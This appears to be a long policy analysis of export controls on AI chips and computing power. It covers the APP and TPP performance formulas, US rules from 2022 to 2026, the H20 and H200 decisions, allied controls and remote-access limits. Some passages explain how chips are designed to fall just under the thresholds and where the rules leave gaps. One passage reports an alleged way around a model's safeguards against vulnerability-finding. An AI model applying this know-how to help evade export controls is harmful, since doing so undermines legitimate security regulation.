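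A processor's speed in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) is multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is any other type, giving a figure in weighted teraflops. Officials based these weights roughly on how well the two types performed in real applications. The first threshold for computers was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one only above 2.5. In setting the threshold, officials took account of the Chinese clusters of ordinary processors that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

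Members set lower limits for the software and technology used to develop or produce computers: 0.04 weighted teraflops on the basic list and 0.1 on the Sensitive List. They derived the 0.04 figure from manufacturers' forecasts of which chips would be in production by the end of 2007. The threshold for computers later rose to 29 weighted teraflops and then, in December 2022, to 70, the figure used in the calculations below.

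Counting only 64-bit operations made sense for the uses officials had in mind. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and a simulation of airflow or a nuclear explosion needs that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Training an AI model requires much less precision, so chipmakers fill AI chips with circuits for 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers. The APP formula counts none of these operations, so a chip without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

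### The American measures for AI chips

The United States uses two other measures in its own rules for AI chips. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

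TPP, like the PDR of the 1980s, is essentially a rate of processing bits. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations. Operations on short numbers, which APP deliberately left out, therefore count again.

Since October 2023 the rules for data-centre chips have had two levels, with stricter treatment for the upper one. A chip reaches a level if it meets either of the combinations shown for it:

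| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Performance density is meant to stop a manufacturer from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones that a buyer could link together again. Nvidia's H100, for example, is one of the main chips for training AI models. Its data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the version used in large servers, but that figure relies on a technique for skipping zeros. The rules count the rate without that technique, which is about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the upper limit. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density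 of about 19.4.

If Nvidia cut this design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, which would keep it at the upper level. Nvidia would have to cut the design into about ten pieces to bring each chip's TPP below 1,600 and free it from both levels. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose some speed.

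Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the limit of 2,400. It appears to be an H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. If its area is the same, its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore meets neither combination for the lower level. Manufacturers can easily design around the formula because it is simple enough for exporters to check easily.

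The next table compares these results with the chips' APP. The APP figures use 64-bit capacities of 67 teraflops for the H100 and 1 teraflop for the H20, and the weight of 0.3 for ordinary processors.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| APP of one chip, in weighted teraflops | 20.1 | 0.3 |
| APP of a server with eight chips | 160.8 | 2.4 |

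The Wassenaar threshold of 70 weighted teraflops covers some AI hardware. A server with eight H100s is well above it, because the H100 is also good at scientific computing. A server with eight H20s reaches about 3 per cent of the threshold, and a buyer would need 234 H20s in one computer to exceed it. Even if officials treat the chips as vector processors, the eight-chip server reaches only 7.2 weighted teraflops. The formula does not add together the performance of separate servers linked through a local area network.

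Some chips much stronger than the weakened H20 also score low, because they have little 64-bit capacity. Nvidia's HGX B300, a later system with eight chips, has about 10 teraflops of 64-bit capacity in total. Under the Wassenaar measure, that gives an APP of 3 weighted teraflops, less than a fiftieth of the score of the older server with eight H100s. Yet each B300 chip performs at least 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 54,000 or more, over three times that of the H100.

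TPP and performance density still leave out most of what Goodman and colleagues found missing from CTP, including memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 4 terabytes a second from it, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. A chip that generates text with a large language model spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so the H20 can rival the H100 at some of this work even though its TPP is less than a sixth as high.

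## How AI chips have been assessed since 2022

The performance formulas that determine which AI chips need a licence rest on a judgement that fast chips would be dangerous if China had them. American officials made that judgement in 2022 and then sought support from allied governments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the new control was unilateral, and the United States would replace it if an export-control body adopted a multilateral one. By early December 2026, no such body had adopted one or published its own assessment of how AI chips would help an army.

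### The reasons given in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three kinds of reason for restricting sales of advanced chips to China:

- Military operations: China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.
- Weapons design: it was using the same technology to improve calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles.
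- Surveillance: it was using AI to track its own citizens without regard for their rights.

Surveillance is a human rights concern rather than a military one.

The most specific evidence in the rule concerned 28 Chinese organisations that were already under American restrictions. The US government had listed four of them in 2015 because it believed their supercomputers were used in nuclear weapons work, and five more in 2019 over very fast supercomputers and military ties. This evidence supports controls on supercomputers better than controls on AI chips, because simulating a nuclear explosion needs the high-precision arithmetic that many AI chips now largely lack. BIS asserted that China was already using AI for military purposes but described no particular system.

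BIS also relied on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. Because of this policy, BIS argued, exporters could no longer tell which products would end up in military hands. In the National Academies' terms, chips sold to China had almost no end-use controllability. Officials were therefore to refuse most licence applications instead of checking each buyer's intentions.

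### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules because some chips below the original limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. Nvidia had designed two such chips, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers by giving them slower connections to other chips. The revision dropped connection speed as a test and added performance density.

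BIS also changed its military reasons, now putting most weight on "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones. It expected them to be useful for uncrewed combat systems, target recognition, battlefield awareness, missile guidance and cyber attacks. The new list described what future models could do, whereas in 2022 BIS had mostly described what it said China was already doing.

This is a broader idea of strategic significance. While a chip that runs a weapons simulation contributes directly to a weapon, one that trains a general-purpose model contributes to whatever the model can later do, which might include planning an air raid or providing customer service. The National Academies' earlier objection that long-term enabling could cover almost anything also applies here. BIS limited the problem by concentrating on chips for data centres and exempting most chips designed for other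 uses, such as gaming.

The revision also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, mainly to stop chips from being passed on. BIS had found reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Officials would normally approve exports to most of the added countries, unless the buyer's parent company was based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

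One public comment challenged the military case for the controls, citing research showing that Chinese weapons mostly used older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons did. It gave no figures for how much computing power either required.

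Another part of BIS's reply to the comments resembles CoCom's deficiency criterion. BIS said it had aimed the 2022 controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but China did not make. This reason gets weaker as Chinese chipmakers improve, and BIS promised to monitor their progress.

### Who assessed the chips and what they published

BIS wrote the rules, and the Defense, State and Energy departments help it review licence applications. BIS said the 2022 controls followed "extensive" consideration across the government, and it cited passages from the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments on China's nuclear build-up, military ambitions and progress in AI. Those passages contain no estimate of what a given number of chips would add.

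BIS also consulted a technical advisory committee, whose members mostly come from industry. The committee helped replace an ambiguous definition of computing speed with total processing performance (TPP). Its members were well placed to define a fast chip, but doing so did not require them to judge how the Chinese armed forces would use one.

A commenter asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish the justifications for its chip and computer controls, or at least show them to its advisory committees. BIS replied that it tried to share background information with the committees, particularly in closed sessions, and had made every effort to release open-source information about its aims. The public therefore has the reasons given in the rules and some answers to exporters' questions, but no equivalent of the 1995 Stanford study, in which Goodman and colleagues listed military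 applications and the computing power each one needed. Officials may have a secret analysis of that kind, but allied governments and outside experts cannot check it unless the US government shares it.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The 2022 rules also restricted American equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese factories could still buy much of what they needed from the Netherlands and Japan, so foreign availability risked making the control ineffective. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon, and Japanese companies make many of the other machines. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, but never published its terms.

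In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would control exports of some of ASML's advanced machines. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, including weapons of mass destruction; to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies; and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The controls began that September. Only the military aim concerns strategic significance as CoCom and Wassenaar use the term.

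Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in the same month and applied them from July 2023. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said they were meant to prevent military use of Japanese technology and were not aimed at any particular country. Neither government named China as the target, although the United States had.

The two governments adopted these controls nationally, without a decision by Wassenaar. They assessed chipmaking machines rather than AI chips, which neither country produces on a large scale. Their reasons were much less detailed than the American ones. They may have made thorough assessments, or may have broadly accepted the American case and negotiated over which machines to cover.

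Washington could also put pressure on its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied American rules to more equipment made abroad with American technology. It exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, so an ally could keep its own licensing system by adopting controls that Washington considered adequate.

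The EU's later common controls on very powerful chips also came without a published assessment of the chips' military value.

### The worldwide rule and the H20

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended chip controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import. The rule thus treated a large quantity of chips as significant even in a friendly country.

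Exporters were due to start complying with most of the US AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend countries outside the favoured group. The administration did not publish a new assessment of the chips' military value.

The administration also changed its mind about Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chip might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the decision to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. The H20 was still just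 as useful in a supercomputer, but officials had given more weight to trade and to keeping Chinese customers.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

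The limit of 21,000 is more than four times the 2023 threshold of 4,800 for the strictest treatment. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. The new limits also cover memory speed.

Exporters must meet several conditions, among them:

- sales to China and Macau of no more than half the number of that product shipped to customers in the United States;
- no delay to American orders, and no diversion of factory capacity that American customers need;
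- no military buyer or military use;
- checks by the Chinese buyer on who can use the chips remotely;
- testing by an independent American laboratory before export.

BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. Under the 2023 reasoning, a chip was dangerous if it could train a model with military uses, as the H200 can. BIS now judged strategic significance relative to American capabilities, so China could have such chips as long as the United States had more and better ones. BIS did not explain in the rule why half the American volume is a safe amount.

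Trade approvals still require someone to judge the buyer. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarizes a New York Times investigation of one approved company, New Matrix, whose registered building near Beijing stood empty. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. These ties do not prove that the chips were meant for a military customer, but reviewers have little reason to trust a company's promise of civilian use if they cannot establish what the company does.

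### What reached China

Figures for the H200 differ enormously because some count licences and others count chips.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies |
| Up to mid-July 2026 | "Minimal" | H200s exported to China |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales of licensed H200-generation products to China |
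| Early November 2026 | About 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had recently obtained |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 | H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong |

The number of approvals comes from records that a congressional committee chairman released (Radar Online, *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress that exports were minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

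By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In August, it began letting in some H200s under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. The figures for early November come from Reuters, as cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

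The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips does not fit Nvidia's accounts if the chips were all sold in that quarter. Sales of $2.4 billion would mean $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, roughly the total if several companies had received 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported stockpile is too large.

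On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. American licences had allowed far more chips than Chinese companies seem to have received, so in 2026 Chinese policy probably restricted H200 supplies more than American policy did.

### Rented computing power

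A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. In mid-November 2026 it issued a rule that treats some of these sales as an end use requiring a licence.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to a total TPP above 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together. A data centre that already owns the chips may also need permission before it starts to serve such a customer. The rule also requires licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand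 and Brazil, and it formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which no one had enforced.

Unlike ordinary list entries, the threshold measures quantity. An H100 has the same rating whether a customer rents one or ten thousand, but training a frontier model takes large numbers of them. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exemption is intended to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, although data centre operators may find it hard to tell what their customers are running.

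It is unclear who chose the 12 million figure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the American law firm WilmerHale, interprets this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau's announcement describes the rule's aim as closing a way around existing restrictions and contains no new military analysis.

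### Pending legislation

Congress was meanwhile preparing to limit the administration's discretion. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As introduced in the House, it would also have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Chip Security Act aims to make chips traceable after export. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment and could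 limit ASML's sales to China, so Congress would be applying an American judgement to a Dutch company.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China increased support for stricter controls in both parties. The scandal raised doubts about enforcement but revealed nothing new about the chips' military usefulness.

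### Evidence that the chips matter militarily

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examined an American army corps that used AI through the Maven targeting system. About 20 people in the corps could do work comparable to that of a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison relies on the corps' own account, and new procedures and other software contributed to the gain. It still shows how AI can be the kind of force multiplier that NATO's planners wanted from technology.

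The Chinese armed forces have also bought American AI chips. In *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022) found 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, in public Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. These records would not include secret contracts or purchases through intermediaries, so the true number is unknown. The finding shows that the military wanted such chips, but not that it needed many of them.

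Evidence about cyber attacks supports the reasoning of 2023 better. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack in the institute's tests, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might have been harder to break into.

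Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so limits on computing power could delay a rival's model. The argument is weaker for missile guidance, because a missile carries only a small computer and its designers may not need a frontier model.

Governments can also get such capabilities without importing chips. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American company, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group used Claude over the internet, so a chip control would not have stopped it. But Anthropic could close the group's accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running a Chinese model on its own chips.

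### Evidence against

There is no reliable public figure for the share of China's AI chips in military use. The share is probably small, since internet companies buy chips by the tens of thousands, and critics conclude that the controls mainly hurt civilian business. But a small share can still be militarily important, because a weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand chips and a government can give it priority over internet companies.

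That possibility also weakens the case for partial limits. Suppose the Chinese military needs 10,000 chips and China imports 300,000 instead of 600,000. The military can still get all it needs, and civilian companies bear the entire loss. Halving imports would reduce China's military strength only if civilian AI development mattered to it, as BIS has argued since 2023. A control meant to deprive the military directly would have to stop both nearly all the imported chips and their Chinese substitutes.

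China makes a growing number of those substitutes. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His department later approved exports of more than four times that many in six months. By August 2026, however, James reported that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. Market share can be misleading here, because Beijing had largely closed the market to Nvidia, so Chinese chips would dominate it even if they were in short supply. In November Chinese companies still faced growing demand for computing power, according to Republic World.

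Supporters argue that selling AI chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long claimed that excluding American companies helps their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The concern about competitors is reasonable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that the restrictions might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

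Beijing's conduct in 2026 is a serious problem for the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Beijing restricted H200 imports precisely to reduce that dependence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, observed that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Earlier and freer sales might have had more effect, but by 2026 years of American restrictions had given China a strong reason to distrust the supply.

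### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The best evidence that export controls hindered Chinese AI developers comes from what those developers have said and done. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries and rented computers abroad, which they would hardly have done if they could get equally good chips at home for the same price. Similarly, Soviet buyers in the 1980s paid at least double for illegal Western goods. Such evidence shows that controls made goods harder or more expensive to get, but not how much progress they prevented.

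DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and selling it to China was legal until the 2023 revision. V3 therefore shows that the 2022 limits were badly drawn and that DeepSeek's engineers used their chips efficiently. DeepSeek's models are often cited as proof that the controls failed, but V3 provides little evidence of what the engineers could have achieved without chips of that quality, or with many more of them.

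Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023. Export controls may account for part of that gap, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start. Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Even if the controls caused the whole gap, governments would still have to decide whether seven months was worth the lost sales and the encouragement they gave Chinese chipmakers.

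## How a multilateral review of AI chips and compute could work

Allied governments that want to assess AI chips themselves could start with the criteria developed by CoCom and Wassenaar. Nvidia's B300, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 54,000, is a good test case.

### The criteria applied to one chip

The B300 would not meet CoCom's arms-use criterion, because Nvidia designed it for commercial data centres. Under the Wassenaar criteria, officials would have to connect it to an item on the Munitions List, such as a missile or an armed drone. That connection is fairly easy to show for a chip in a weapons laboratory but harder for one that trains a general-purpose model.

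James Lewis of CEPA, a research institute on transatlantic affairs, doubts that advanced chips matter much. He argues that chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons, and that Russia did not need advanced ones to invade Ukraine. The invasion shows that countries can fight without such chips, but the criterion is whether the chips would make an armed force stronger. The American corps that used AI to select targets is better evidence on that question.

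The B300 fairly clearly fails the know-how criterion. A buyer gets neither its design nor its manufacturing process, and would need very advanced factories to copy it. Chipmaking machines fit this criterion much better.

China clearly has a deficiency today, but nobody can say with confidence how long it will last. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes how Chinese companies stockpiled older Dutch lithography machines before the Netherlands extended its controls to those machines in September 2024. The companies now print each pattern in several passes, which produces more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise make. Officials would have to estimate how many usable chips this method yields, then decide what counts as a "reasonable period" for catching up, a term CoCom never defined.

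Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion covers goods available from suppliers outside the participating states. Huawei's chips count because China is not a member. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member either, so under a literal reading even an Nvidia chip made there counts as foreign competition, although American law already covers it.

The United States has also tried to make Huawei's chips less attractive abroad. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Chinese-designed AI chips "risks violating" its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may deter buyers in other countries, but it can do little to reduce the supply inside China, which matters most for this criterion. China can therefore get some weaker chips without the members' help. It is unclear whether it can get anything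 comparable to the B300 in quantity.

Controllability is mixed. Few companies design such chips, and most buyers are large, but a chip is small and may pass through several countries. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, for example. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers sent through Malaysia went on to undeclared destinations. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

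The B300 does best on clear specification, because anyone with its data sheet can calculate its TPP. Even so, the United States and the EU set different limits. The National Law Review gives the EU limits in force since 20 November as a TPP of 6,000, or 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 if the chip is designed for data centres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 would need an American licence but fall outside these EU entries. The B300 is far above both sets of limits, so the difference matters only for weaker chips, including those that a manufacturer designs to fall between the two.

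Together, the criteria support listing the B300 if governments accept that training general-purpose models is a military use, but they do not show how many B300s would be dangerous.

### Quantity, time and efficiency

CoCom's members could assess a milling machine on its own, because one machine can make a propeller. One B300 cannot train a frontier model. The American rule on rented computing power therefore adds up the TPP of all the chips involved, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how much hardware exceeds its limit of 12 million:

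| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Total TPP ignores how well the chips are connected. During training, chips constantly exchange results, and fast chips with slow links are idle much of the time. A thousand chips in one hall can do more than a thousand spread over ten sites, even though their total TPP is the same. Wassenaar's formula errs in the other direction because it does not add together the performance of servers on a local network.

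TPP also measures speed, whereas training a model takes a total number of operations. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations a second. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At full rated speed, a customer with 12 million TPP would need about 133 million seconds, or more than four years, to perform that many.

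A customer can make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s, which matched the H100 in TPP and had a combined TPP of about 32 million. A company with a combined TPP of 12 million could in principle have trained the same model in a little under three times as long, if its cluster had enough memory. A limit on speed therefore mainly delays training, unless it also limits how long the customer may rent.

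Better training methods reduce the computing needed to train a given model. If they halved it every year, then after three years a fixed threshold would permit a model that had originally needed eight times the threshold amount. This would call for a lower threshold. But chips also get faster and cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary business. As with the computers of the 1990s, these opposing pressures may eventually leave no workable threshold.

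Electricity use is another possible measure. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A government can check a power connection more easily than the contents of a server hall. But newer chips do more computation with the same power, so a power limit would need frequent revision too.

### Clusters, rented access and model weights

Existing rules cover individual chips more fully than anything else. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026 and counts only entries written specifically to control the item in question.

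| Object | United States | EU list | Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI chip | Covered by TPP and density | Covered by TPP and density | No TPP threshold; some AI servers covered as computers |
| Cluster | Covered abroad if it gives Chinese or certain other companies more than 12 million TPP | Chips and machines covered, with no limit on total quantity | No limit on total quantity |
| Rented access | Same limit | No entry | No entry |
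| Model weights | No general entry; one temporary order in 2026 | No entry | No entry |

A list entry for a cluster would be hard to enforce at the border because a buyer can assemble one from many small shipments, so officials need to know the total delivered to each destination. The November rule gives this work to sellers, who must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

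Restricted customers are companies that are based in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or have a parent company there, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). This follows an approach that BIS confirmed in May for chip sales. A subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). CoCom's controls depended mainly on where goods were going, but destination is a much less useful test when customers can connect from anywhere.

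The legal basis for controlling rented access is uncertain even in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence for chips sold to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power.

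The rule also has two gaps. It applies only to data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company that cannot rent chips in Malaysia could, under this rule, rent them in Virginia. BIS also counts data centres together only if they are linked, so a customer using several suppliers might stay under the limit at each of three unconnected sites.

In 2003, Wassenaar's members agreed to require permission for exports of unlisted dual-use items to countries under certain arms embargoes, if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may have a military use. This agreement might help, because it would let a government stop chips too weak to be listed from reaching an army in such a country. But it refers to transferring items, and someone who rents out access to a computer doesn't transfer the computer. Members that wanted to cover rented access would first have to agree that it counts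 as an export, or control it under some other law.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted those whose weights were already public. It also exempted models with unpublished weights if they had needed less computing than the most powerful public model. This was in effect an automatic test of foreign availability, because the threshold would rise whenever a developer in any country published a stronger model. BIS believed that no model met the conditions at the time, and the control ended with the rest of the rule.

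On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it a detailed written case.

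Anthropic shut the models off for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The episode shows that a government can quickly stop access to a model that runs on its developer's computers, though many harmless users lose access too. A government could not quickly cut off someone who had already copied the weights.

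In October 2026 China's commerce and technology ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that need a licence or are forbidden. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that they include tools for generating malicious code and for finding vulnerabilities. Several entries depend on what a system can do or where someone uses it. A multilateral review could define dangerous models similarly, by their results in agreed tests. Such a definition would stay relevant as training became more efficient, but exporters could no longer tell from a data sheet whether a model was controlled, and two laboratories might test the same model and disagree.

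### Where governments could hold the review

Wassenaar has the widest membership of the possible forums, and a control adopted there would apply in 42 countries. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the Netherlands and Japan prefer multilateral decisions to acting alone. It says this is because neither government can control items beyond the Wassenaar list, but that is inconsistent with the national controls both adopted in 2023. The greater obstacle is Russia's veto. SIPRI says negotiations over new entries are difficult even without a veto.

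A smaller group could leave Russia out and bring Taiwan in. Just Security proposes that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan begin with chipmaking machines and later cover the rest of the supply chain. The STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026, would require the State Department to work out shared aims with allies. Taiwan has already promised in a trade agreement to write into its own law the American rule covering foreign goods made with American technology.

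These governments control most of what goes into an AI chip, so they could assess the chips and act on the result. They have less control over compute once it is installed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened controls on China, and their governments would have to inspect the data centres on their territory. A group of chip-producing countries would therefore need at least an agreement with such countries.

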